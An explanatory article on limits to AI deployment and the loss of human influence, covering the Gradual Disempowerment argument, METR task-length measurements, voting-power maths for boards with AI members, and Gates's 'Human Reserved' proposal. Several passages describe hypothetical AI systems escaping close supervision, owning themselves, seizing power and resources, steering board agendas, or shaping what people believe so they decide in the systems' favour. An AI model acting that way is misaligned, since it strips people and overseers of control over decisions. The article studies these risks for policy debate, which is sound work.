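# Limits on AI deployment and the balance of political and economic power between people and machines

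## Why people propose limits on where AI is used

A deployment limit is a rule on where, how much or on what terms people may use an AI system. Examples include a law that reserves certain public offices for humans and a tax on automated work. People who want such rules worry that if machines come to do most of the work and make many of the decisions, the people who used to do both will lose influence because much less will depend on them. Opponents answer that the rules would cost a great deal, that competitors without them would pull ahead, and that ordinary law and redistribution can protect people well enough.

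A hypothetical benefits office must decide whether an AI system may take over its caseworkers' duties. The caseworkers read claims, check documents, chase missing ones and decide who qualifies. A trial finds that the system makes fewer mistakes than they do, works through the night and treats similar cases the same way. This would be a large benefit to someone who would otherwise wait two months for a wrong answer, and any argument against using the system has to outweigh it.

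An error rate measures how well an office applies its rules, but not who can change the rules or what happens when a rule is bad. A caseworker ordered to cut off everyone who missed an appointment can object, delay, make an exception for a man who was in hospital, or call a journalist. She can also use that freedom to favor her friends. Either way, the ministry has to keep enough caseworkers willing to do the job. Once an AI system does the work, the ministry needs only a supplier and a change of settings, so automation could make the office more accurate and also harder to resist.

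### Using a system and building it

Limits on deployment are separate from limits on development, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model or a pause on training. A country could build the most capable systems in the world but keep them out of its courts, or ban all new training but let today's models run all its benefits offices. Development rules mostly bind the few companies that train the leading models, whereas deployment rules apply to every employer and ministry that might want to use one, so regulators have many more people to persuade or police.

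The two kinds of rule also address different fears. Someone who expects an AI system to escape its makers' control has good reason to stop them from building it. The case for deployment limits is meant to hold even if every system does exactly what its operator asks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes that case at length, and most later discussion starts from it. The title refers to people losing influence as machines replace them step by step in the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover.

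### The argument, step by step

Economies and governments serve people tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why they do so now. People control them explicitly by voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. Institutions also need people. Firms need workers, armies need soldiers and ministries need officials, so they would ruin themselves if they ruined the population. Kulveit and colleagues consider this implicit control more important than the explicit kind. They also think it is easier to overlook, because no society has ever had to do without it.

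The economic part of the argument rests on two figures for the United States. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, a share that the paper describes as remarkably stable for over a century. The two are connected. People can buy coffee because they are paid to work, and the coffee reaches them because farmers, truckers and baristas are paid too. Neither figure measures influence directly, and the labor share could change in the next twenty years despite its long stability. But the figures show how much of the economy would have to change. If machines took over the work and households found no other income, consumer spending would fall along with wages.

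Replacing people with AI therefore weakens their power both as workers and as consumers. They have little leverage in a strike if the employer can run the plant without them, or in a boycott if they have no money to spend. Where markets or governments already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may also pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. For example, a media company that earns money from compulsive viewing could use AI to increase it.

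Power could shift from people to machines without anyone wanting it to. A firm that insists on human review of every decision loses ground to one that does not. A company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while an accountant takes years to train. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for their staff but have few such obligations for software. Young people who expect machines to take over a profession stop training for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how the first adopters would do well. Only later would a company board try to overrule its AI advisers and see the share price fall because the machines' strategy was better.

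Governments have long depended on citizens for tax revenue, for soldiers and police, and for the officials who apply laws to individual people. A government that funds itself from the profits of AI companies and polices the streets with machines has less to lose by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from sources that don't depend on its citizens' work, such as oil. Culture has also depended on people. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write and pass on much of what circulates. This is the most speculative part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", the volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which entered the training data of later models through news coverage, though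 they acknowledge that the harm was small.

If AI weakens people's influence in one part of society, the other parts may not be able to restore it. Voters could, for instance, make the state tax AI profits and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would mostly move the burden to the state. People who live on state payments no longer have a taxpayer's leverage over the state, and the state has gained leverage over them. The influence that the economy, culture and government have on each other can also harm people. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to win favorable policy and attitudes, and a company that gains from replacing workers can do the same. Losing influence in one area therefore makes people more likely to lose it in others.

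How bad the outcome would be depends on whether people's disempowerment is relative or absolute. In the relative case, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, through shares or a basic income, while a growing part of the economy and the state runs without regard to what they want. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs in an enormously wealthy world, because they cannot outbid AI-run businesses for land and energy, or because supply chains that only humans need have collapsed. Relative disempowerment is hard to spot, since GDP rises and public services may well improve. Readers will disagree about whether it is bad, because someone who cares only about living standards could see no loss. The paper argues that humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources to its own ends, and with it the means to stop its situation from getting worse.

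The argument depends most on the claim that people who are less needed will be less well served. The right to vote does not depend on having a job, and a population that kept firm control of its government could in principle order it to look after the unemployed. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but lose their substance, as politicians rely on AI systems to advise on laws, draft them and carry them out. This is a forecast, and whether history supports it is a separate question. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of this is. The objections it lists include that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, and that the outcome might fall well short of catastrophe.

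### Whose power over whom

When people talk about losing power "to AI", they mix up three relationships, and a rule that helps with one may not help with the others.

One worry about the balance of power between people and AI systems is that people will no longer make decisions or be able to regain control of them. At a benefits office, for example, no one would understand why the system refuses certain claims well enough to change it. Kulveit and colleagues think close supervision may fail because the systems' work would be too fast, large and complex for people to follow. They add that some systems may in effect own themselves.

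AI can concentrate power in the few people who own the systems. This is an older kind of problem, since humans are still in charge, though very few of them. A supplier that runs the benefits system for a whole country has more power over the ministry than any caseworker ever had. Kulveit and colleagues note that economists have mostly worried about this concentration, and they want to add the loss of human power to machines as a concern.

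David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, discussed both relations in an interview with Wilbin in August 2025. The interviewer raised the natural objection that if humans own all the AI systems, the profits will flow back to humans and make them richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that ownership has failed to protect people before. The English aristocracy held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but missed most of the new wealth, and kings who once owned everything became figureheads. These examples are good evidence that people can keep legal title after losing power, but weaker evidence about machines, because in both cases it was other people who gained. Duvenaud conceded that he had no decisive argument that humans would fail to keep a small share forever. Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't settle which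 humans would receive the profits.

The relationship between citizens and the state can go wrong even if no rogue machine or billionaire is involved. Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He imagines a country where 30 or 40% of people have no work and plenty of time to protest. His interviewer saw a tension in this, since people with free time and AI helpers should have more political power. Duvenaud agreed, and said governments would crack down for that reason. His argument, which is plausible but has no test case, is that they could no longer tolerate as much protest as they do now and would no longer need people to move about freely and get to work.

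Considering each power relationship separately shows what a given remedy can do. Generous state payments would narrow the gap between owners and everyone else, but would make citizens more dependent on the state. A law against AI systems owning property would stop a machine from building up a fortune, but would not affect the fortunes of the people who own the machines. Human caseworkers with real discretion mainly protect people from the state, and don't protect anyone from a dominant supplier of other goods or services.

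### How far machines can replace people

All of this assumes that machines can do the work. The best-known measurements of whether they can come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length. By early 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the leading models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then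 had.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a revised measurement of the length of tasks AI models can finish, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Using figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

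The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their absolute level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a steady doubling need not mean steady progress in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

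A METR task that takes a person a working week is also very different from a week of somebody's job. The earlier test consisted mainly of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear success criteria, and METR compares the human times to those of a new hire who does not know the project. Records from inside AI companies show more modest results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a threshold of 80% reliability instead of 50% and gets task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the models' favor. He is arguing a case, and these are research tasks at AI companies. Still, a benefits office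 would care more about the 80% threshold than the 50% one, and would probably want reliability above 80%.

None of these tests covers casework. A system could probably do much of the checking and calculating at the benefits office now, but deciding whether a claimant's excuse is credible is probably a judgment task, where models lag. The measurements therefore do not show that machines can replace most workers today, but they do show machines becoming able to do checkable work so quickly that a society that wants rules about replacing workers has reason to choose them before it happens.

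### The kinds of limit

Kulveit and colleagues propose several limits themselves, though they expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Some people would have no special limits at all and would protect the public by other means. The rest of the proposals fall into five kinds, and the benefits office could meet any of them:

- Reservation. The law keeps a kind of work, an office or a decision for people even where a machine could do it, so only a human caseworker may decide a claim.
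- A required human decision. The system may do all the preparation, but a person has to approve the result before it takes effect.
- Limits on the system. It may answer questions and flag problems, say, but it has no power to stop a payment.
- Limits on ownership. AI systems may not hold property or trade on their own account, whoever runs them.
- Tax. The office may automate as much as it likes and pays a charge for doing so, which the government can spend on keeping people in work elsewhere.

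## What it means for people to matter in a collective decision

Each of these limits would keep something for people, such as a job, a signature or the revenue from a tax. Whether it also gives them a say is harder to tell, because "power" can mean several things. A more exact term is human relevance: the degree to which outcomes depend on what people contribute, want or decide. It has three parts:

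- People are needed if an institution would suffer when they withdrew their work, money or cooperation.
- They have formal authority if the law lets them make or overturn a decision, whether or not they ever do.
- They have real influence if their own judgment changes the outcome. The amount depends on how often it does so and how large the change is.

### Needed, authorized or influential

A hospital would have to close wards within days if its cleaners stopped work. But no cleaner has a legal right to decide how the hospital treats patients, and the managers may never ask for a cleaner's opinion. The cleaners could turn the hospital's need for them into influence by striking, provided they can organize and the law lets them, but a cleaner who stopped work alone would lose her job.

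A shareholder with 10% of the votes in a company where someone else holds 60% has only authority. She can vote on every motion but cannot change any result, and the company would lose nothing if she sold her shares. A minister's retired predecessor may be in the opposite position. She holds no office and the ministry runs well without her, but the minister phones her before hard decisions and often changes his mind after talking to her.

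It can be difficult to know whether an institution needs people before they leave. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe what happened when the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. Then service got worse, especially for customers with unusual problems, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna had needed more of its staff than it thought, but this was little help to them at the time, because workers' bargaining power depends on how much the employer believes it needs them.

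### Power over people and power to act

People can also lose relevance without anyone giving them orders. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over someone, the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do, from power to act, the capacity to do a broad range of things. Bales is mostly interested in the capacity to build a good life.

Power over others does not always disempower them. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Power becomes domination when it is illegitimate, for instance because the person holding it can ignore the interests of those under it. On one view that Bales discusses, being able to ignore those interests is enough for domination, even if the person never does so. On that view, a supplier that could stop any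 claimant's payments at will would dominate all claimants, including those it always paid on time.

Domination always has a loser, but people can gain power to act without taking it from anyone else. A researcher who cures a cancer becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients. So the fact that AI systems can do more doesn't imply that people can do less. An argument for that conclusion needs another premise, such as that the systems will take land and energy that people need, or that someone will use them to coerce people.

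Bales calls the loss of power to build a good life "incapacitation". He uses "disenfranchisement" for the larger loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilization. People can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of his scenarios, they keep Earth and live well on it while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. Bales accepts that some readers would not call this disempowerment. The scenario is close to the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and people disagree about both for the same reason.

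Bales's analysis also complicates the idea that being needed keeps people safe. He argues that AI systems that seized power, a possibility he considers speculative, would have a reason to control people only if they could use human labor or had something to fear from human resistance. Systems far too capable to need human labor or fear resistance might leave people alone, or might take the resources people live on without giving them orders. Slaveholders held people in slavery because they needed them, so being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse.

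### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Real influence has to be estimated, unlike formal authority, which is easy to look up. For votes, the standard tool is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) defines a voter's power as the share of all possible vote patterns in which she is pivotal, meaning that she could have changed the result by changing only her own vote. With *n* voters who can each say yes or no, there are 2ⁿ patterns. The share is also the probability that she will be pivotal if everyone votes independently and each person is equally likely to say yes or no.

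Maria sits on a three-member board that decides by majority. The other two members can vote yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no, each with probability 1/4. Maria's vote decides the outcome only if they split. They split in two of the four cases, so she is pivotal with probability 1/2.

If an AI system takes one of the other seats, votes independently, and is equally likely to vote yes or no, Maria is still pivotal with probability 1/2. The formula depends only on how the other members vote, not on whether they are people or machines.

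If AI systems fill both other seats, Maria's chance of casting the deciding vote depends on the probability that they agree, *q*. She decides the outcome only when they split, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. If the systems are independent, *q* is 1/2 and her chance stays at 1/2. At *q* = 0.9 it falls to 0.1. If they always agree, it is zero, although she still has a third of the votes and every legal right she had before.

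Two human directors who always followed the same party line would do the same to her, so the problem is older than AI. But an organization can fill any number of seats with copies of one model, and different seats may end up with related models even if nobody plans it. According to figures that Chin and colleagues cite, three companies supplied 88% of the language-model use that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025.

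Abizadeh and Vetta distinguish a priori power, which follows from the voting rules alone, from a posteriori power, which also depends on how people tend to vote. Maria's a posteriori power can fall to zero even though her a priori power stays at 1/2 throughout. A priori power therefore comes close to measuring formal authority. *Voting in the European Union*, a study of how to share out votes among member states, likewise warns that the Penrose–Banzhaf figure describes potential rather than actual power.

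Maria may also get what she wants without having any influence. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) distinguishes being decisive from being successful, which means ending up on the winning side. If Maria's votes are independent of the two AI systems' votes, she wins whenever they split and half the time when they agree, so her probability of winning is 1 − *q*/2. If the systems always agree, she is on the winning side half the time, by luck. If she also shared their views, she would win nearly every vote and still have no influence.

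Counting only pivotal votes is arguably too strict. When three directors all vote yes, none of them is pivotal, even though they made the decision together. Abizadeh and Vetta propose a Recursive Measure that gives partial credit to voters on the winning side. Maria's credit for a unanimous yes is her average credit across the three patterns left by removing one yes vote. She gets full credit in the two where she still votes yes, because she is pivotal there, and none in the one where her vote was removed, so her average is 2/3. She gets the same credit for a unanimous no. On the board with two AI systems, her score is 1 − 2*q*/3.

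| How often the two AI systems agree (*q*) | Maria is pivotal | Maria is on the winning side | Recursive Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 1 (always) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The Recursive Measure is a sensible way to divide responsibility for a decision, but it is less useful for judging whether people can still change course. Maria's 0.33 in the last row comes entirely from votes in which she wanted what the systems would have chosen anyway.

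At least one real board has an AI system with a vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced that SKAI, a neural network, would join the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it beside the human directors at the end of 2025. The vote gives SKAI formal authority, but estimating its influence would require counting the decisions in which the human directors split so closely that SKAI's vote settled the outcome. SKAI also analyzes the board's decisions since 2008. If it tends to vote as past boards did, it may often agree with the directors who sat on them, in which case the assumption that votes are independent fails.

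### An official with an AI adviser

Most public decisions are made without a vote. At a benefits office, for example, a single official decides each claim, perhaps with advice from an AI system. Suppose she handles 100 claims. On her own, she would have decided 30 of them differently from the system's recommendation, but she actually departs from the recommendation in 5.

Her presence changes 5 outcomes in 100 compared with an office that carried out every recommendation. She and the system agree in 70 cases, so her influence can't be seen in those. In the remaining 25, the outcome is the opposite of what she would have decided alone. One might conclude that the system has overridden her in 25 of the 30 cases where her judgment could have made a difference.

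In some of those 25 cases, the system may have persuaded her with good reasons. Suppose that in 15 of them it pointed to a medical letter she had overlooked, and she read it and changed her mind. A colleague could have done the same without taking away her power, because she still made the decision, and with better information. In the other 10, she had doubts but let the recommendation stand because the queue was long, or because her manager asks for a written explanation only when she disagrees. She lost influence only in those 10 cases, some of which may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

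The office could test whether an official weighs the reasons or defers by including some deliberately wrong recommendations in a test set. An official who weighs the reasons should reject most of them. If she accepts wrong recommendations about as often as right ones, she is deferring. The rate at which officials depart from AI advice in field studies cannot by itself distinguish the two. An official who accepted 95 recommendations because she agreed with them leaves the same record as one who accepted 95 but deferred on 25 of them, unless someone asked for their judgment before they saw the advice.

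The number of departures also doesn't measure their size. The 5 might be small corrections to payments, while the 25 might include cases where people lost their income.

Even the figure of 30 may change. Chin and colleagues found in an experiment that people who had practiced fractions with an AI assistant solved 57% of test problems after losing it without warning, against 73% for people who never had it. Casework is different from fractions, but if an official's own judgment weakens or drifts toward the system's, she will disagree with it less often. Her record would then show fewer overridden judgments even though she was contributing less. Bales mentions a related form of power, in which AI systems shape what people want and believe, so that people still make the decisions but make them in the systems' favor.

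### Agendas, framing and understanding

The calculations so far treat the question being voted on as fixed, but whoever chooses the question may have more power than anyone who votes on it. In the earlier example, Maria votes alongside two AI systems that agree 90% of the time. If she has a veto, so that a proposal needs a majority that includes her, she is pivotal whenever at least one system votes yes, and her chance of being pivotal rises from 0.1 to 0.55. But the veto only lets her block proposals. Her own proposal still fails if neither system backs it, and the board never votes on it if she cannot put it on the agenda.

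Someone without a vote can even decide the result by choosing the order of business. Imagine that the benefits office has money to spend and that its board consists of three people. Each has a different ranking:

- Ana prefers hiring staff to raising payments, and raising payments to buying software.
- Ben prefers raising payments to buying software, and buying software to hiring staff.
- Carla prefers buying software to hiring staff, and hiring staff to raising payments.

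Hiring beats higher payments, higher payments beat software, and software beats hiring, each by two votes to one. If the board votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the option held back until the last round always wins, as long as members vote for what they prefer. If the board starts with hiring against higher payments, hiring wins and then loses to software. If it starts with higher payments against software, higher payments win and then lose to hiring. An AI system that drafts the agenda could therefore choose the outcome, even though each human director keeps a Penrose–Banzhaf score of 1/2 and no machine has a vote. Not all sets of preferences form a cycle like this, but where one option would beat all the others, the system could still change the outcome by leaving that option out.

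The same thing can happen when an organization sets its goals. Chin and colleagues worry about companies that take their strategic goals from AI-written plans. They argue that such plans favor what is easy to measure in the short term, such as revenue or market share, and that a company can drift away from what it cares about without making any single decision that looks wrong. They suggest that AI systems might supply analysis for big strategic choices but not propose the goals. People outside an organization can also influence its goals. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, describes SKAI's first board meeting, where one item was how to carry out the president's directives on large infrastructure projects.

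A system can also influence a decision by how it presents a case. Chin and colleagues recount that Dutch authorities used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag benefit applicants as "high-risk". The flags discriminated against some groups, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. An official who opens a flagged file may have the same legal options as with any other file, but she starts out suspicious.

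Finally, people need to understand what their decisions do. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of finding out what is happening, deciding, acting, and looking again. An official who cannot tell which claimants a new rule has hurt may have the deciding vote on that rule every year and never correct it. An independent audit might help, but giving her more authority would not.

### One person's control and a group's

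Maria's score did not change when an AI system took one of the other seats, but the humans lost power as a group. With three human directors, human votes settle every decision. With two humans and one independent AI system, the AI system decides whenever the humans disagree, which is half the time, but the humans still get anything they agree on. With one human and two AI systems that always agree, the AI systems decide everything. Individual scores show a loss only once AI systems hold both of the other seats.

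In an election with about a million voters who each choose independently and at random, one voter has roughly a 1 in 1,250 chance of being pivotal, but the electorate as a whole fully determines the result. Tiny individual influence is normal in a democracy, so it cannot by itself be evidence that machines have disempowered anyone.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so a person doesn't control the sunrise, or a vote that two AI systems were always going to win for them. The definition applies to a person, a company, a government or humanity, so anyone who claims that there is control has to specify who has it and over what level of goals. It also allows for control without close supervision, as when a shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep.

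Giving one group more control can leave another with less. Citizens restrain a government by voting, and a government can restrain citizens by limiting what they may say. AI that helps the government enforce its rules may increase its control over citizens and reduce their control over it. In a benefits office, the discretion that lets a caseworker resist a bad order also makes it harder for an elected minister to carry out a good one. Keeping human caseworkers would preserve human influence in the office but limit what voters could achieve through the minister.

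People can lose control without machines gaining it. If many firms and ministries depend on the same few AI suppliers, one failure could leave all of them unable to do their work. Sensible local choices can also weaken people as a whole. Each ministry that lets an AI system draft its options may meet its own targets more reliably, and its officials would be right to feel in control. But citizens might find that every ministry now offers them the same short list of options.

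## Reserving kinds of work for people

Many people want a human caseworker to handle their claim because they expect a machine to get it wrong. That reason weakens as machines improve, so the case for a reserved domain (work that only people may do) has to hold even when a machine does the work as well as a caseworker, or better.

### Weizenbaum's objection

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in a program that understood nothing, and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with programs like it.

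Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. He used "deciding" to mean calculating an answer from rules, which a computer can do. Choosing takes judgment, which people get from living a human life. A program might reach the same verdicts as a good judge without having lived such a life. Weizenbaum thought it obscene for a program to replace a judge, a therapist or anyone else whose role depends on respect, understanding and love. He also worried that when computer systems were too large for anyone to understand, officials could act on the output without anybody taking responsibility.

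A woman who can't afford a therapist may prefer a program to nothing, and if she feels better for it, it is hard to say whom a ban would protect. The argument for reserving work for people is stronger in criminal courts. A community delivers a verdict in the name of all its members, so a defendant who would be happy with a machine judge can't decide for everyone else whether to allow one.

### Gates's "Human Reserved"

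Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, took up the idea on 26 August 2026 in *The turbulent AI era is here*, an essay on his website. He calls the work society would keep for people "Human Reserved", by analogy with a nature reserve. People could build on that land, "but we choose not to because the loss would be too great," as quoted in HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work*.

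Gates (2026) writes in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* that no robot could or should have done the work of the people who cared for his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. They knew when his father was hungry even if he couldn't tell them. Gates also thinks a robot shouldn't tell someone that she has an incurable disease, though doing so would not be technically difficult.

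Gates also has an economic reason for reserving work for people. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged reprint of the essay, he suggests reserving a role when machines would displace many people who can't easily change jobs. His example is a 55-year-old who has spent his whole career in construction and would be unlikely to find elder care fulfilling. Some jobs might open to AI gradually, over years or decades. In education and mental health care, a person would stay in charge and use AI to do more.

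This differs from the usual argument for keeping a human in the loop, where a person must review or approve what an AI system recommends or does. As Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) points out, the reviewer is normally there because the system makes mistakes, and Gates wants a reason that would still hold if it stopped making them.

In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, Gates names childcare and jury service as work people are clearly better suited to. He distinguishes jobs reserved for people permanently from those reserved temporarily to protect workers who can't realistically start a new career, such as older manufacturing workers. Asked how far this could go, he said that "in a very extreme form" 40% of jobs could initially be reserved, and that he couldn't get the number any higher. *The 'Human Reserved' imperative* (Fong,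 2026) presents the 40% as what governments could realistically achieve, which is more than Gates claimed.

Gates told GeekWire that he had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to go through ways of reaching the 40%, and that they included shorter workdays and earlier retirement. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 40% of today's work has something irreplaceably human about it. If reserved work took up 30% of the hours that people work now, and everyone doing it worked a quarter fewer hours, it would employ 40% as many people as have jobs today. Each would earn less, though, unless hourly pay went up.

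Reports disagree about whether Gates wants to forbid automation in reserved jobs or only tax it. According to The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens*, he proposes "tax rather than prohibition". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), which draws on a New York Times interview, reports that he wants both a ban on replacing people in some jobs and a tax on AI use. Gates's essay fits the Inquirer's version better. He proposes the reserve and the tax separately, and Tom's Guide's *'Human Reserved’* quotes him as writing that "we should designate some jobs as Human Reserved." He also asks how to stop companies from using robots in reserved work, which would be an odd question if they only had to pay a tax. But he hasn't drafted a rule, and he told Axios that he wouldn't want to ban AI completely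 from education or health care.

Gates admits he doesn't know who should decide which work to reserve, or by what criteria. He expects countries to choose differently. In a passage that The National quotes, he says some may insist on human care for the elderly, while Japan, which is short of young workers, may welcome robots. He also doesn't know what happens to trade when one country lets robots make something and another doesn't. That problem seems much worse for jobs whose products can be imported. A country that reserves furniture-making for people would still face imports of robot-made chairs, but care such as bathing a hospital patient has to be done on site.

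Fong also warns that it is hard to tell when a tool stops helping a worker and starts displacing her, and that companies may comply only in name, for example by keeping one nurse on a ward to sign whatever the system writes.

### Why a preference for people may need a law

Gates argues that letting families pay for human carers is no substitute for a ban on automating the work, because competition takes that option away. A nursing home that keeps its staff has to charge more than an automated competitor. It may close even if quite a few families would pay somewhat more for human care, because there are too few of them to keep it open. A ban that covers every home removes the competitive disadvantage of keeping staff.

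Another reason for a common rule is to protect workers' political leverage, which ties reserved work to the wider worry about human relevance. Nurses as a group lose almost nothing when one family picks a cheaper robot, but if every family does, hospitals and ministries can manage without nurses and have little reason to fear a strike. Each family has little reason to consider this when choosing, just as a driver has little reason to consider how her own car affects the city's air.

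Lifting a reservation would also be easier than returning automated work to people, which is a good argument for reserving too much at first. A country that reserves nursing for people and regrets it can allow machines to do it the following year. To reverse the automation of nursing, it would need people who know how to nurse and people who can teach them, and training enough of both may take a decade.

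But if a machine gives fewer wrong doses than a nurse, reserving the work for nurses will harm some patients who would otherwise have been safe, for as long as the rule lasts. Gates thinks society can accept "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. That is plausible if the inefficiency means higher bills, but much less so if it means wrong doses, so any decision to reserve medical work for people has to take into account what the machine would do better.

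### Which work to reserve

Zoning is one way to organize the choice. A model from 2025 sorts activities into Adaptation Zones, Hybrid Zones and Non-Adaptation Zones. As the names suggest, people would adjust to AI in the first kind of zone, share the work with it in a Hybrid Zone, and carry on without it in a Non-Adaptation Zone. Gates's jury would belong in a Non-Adaptation Zone, and his classroom, where a teacher stays in charge and uses AI, in a Hybrid Zone. Zoning has an advantage over a list of protected jobs, because a government that draws up zones also has to say where AI is welcome. It still needs criteria for drawing the boundaries, and people who favor reserved work have at least five in mind:

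- Dignity. Some acts lose their point, or become insulting, if no person performs them. This is Weizenbaum's criterion, and better machines don't weaken it.
- Accountability. Someone must be able to explain a decision and take the blame for it. She may not have to do the work herself, as long as she understands it well enough to answer for it.
- Livelihood. The people who do the job now could not find another. The reason lapses when they retire, so it supports temporary protection only.
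- Keeping skills alive. Society needs some people who can take over when the system fails, or who can tell that it has failed. A fraction of the present workforce might be enough.
- Political leverage. An employer or a government should have to depend on people who are able to refuse. This takes a large workforce, or at least control of tasks that can't wait.

An occupation can include some tasks that meet most of these criteria and others that fully meet only one. The table applies the criteria to five of a hospital nurse's tasks. A nurse could reasonably dispute several of the entries.

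| Task | Dignity | Accountability | Livelihood | Skills | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up notes | No | In part | Yes | In part | No |
| Watching patients overnight | No | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giving medication | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washing and turning a patient | Depends on the patient | No | Yes | In part | In part |
| Telling a patient that she is dying | Yes | In part | No | Yes | No |

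Most nurses would probably be glad to let a machine write their notes. Nobody's dignity suffers, and a nurse who reads and signs the record can still be held responsible for it. But if notes take up a quarter of a nurse's shift, the hospital could employ fewer nurses, or it could keep them all and give patients more of their time. Whether automating the notes threatens anyone's livelihood therefore depends more on the hospital's budget than on the task.

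Machines seem well suited to overnight patient monitoring because they don't get tired, so the main reason to reserve it for people is to preserve their skills. A nurse who has never watched a patient get worse hour by hour may not notice when the monitoring system misses it. In an experiment by Chin and colleagues, people who had practiced fractions with an AI assistant did worse once they lost it, which suggests that the danger is real, though nursing skills may hold up differently. Instead of reserving every shift, a hospital could maintain these skills by having each nurse do the monitoring herself one night in ten.

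Reserving the job of giving medication for human nurses strengthens their bargaining power more than reserving any other nursing task, because doses can't wait until a strike is over. It is also the task where a more accurate machine would help patients most. People who want to protect nurses' leverage and people who want to prevent wrong doses will therefore disagree about whether to reserve this job, even if they agree on all the facts.

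Reserving care work for people doesn't always protect patients' dignity. Some patients find it comforting when a nurse washes them, while others find it humiliating to be washed by a stranger and would rather use a machine. A law that reserved washing for people in the name of dignity would override the wishes of the second group. It would be better to let patients choose, provided that the hospital still employs enough people to give them a choice.

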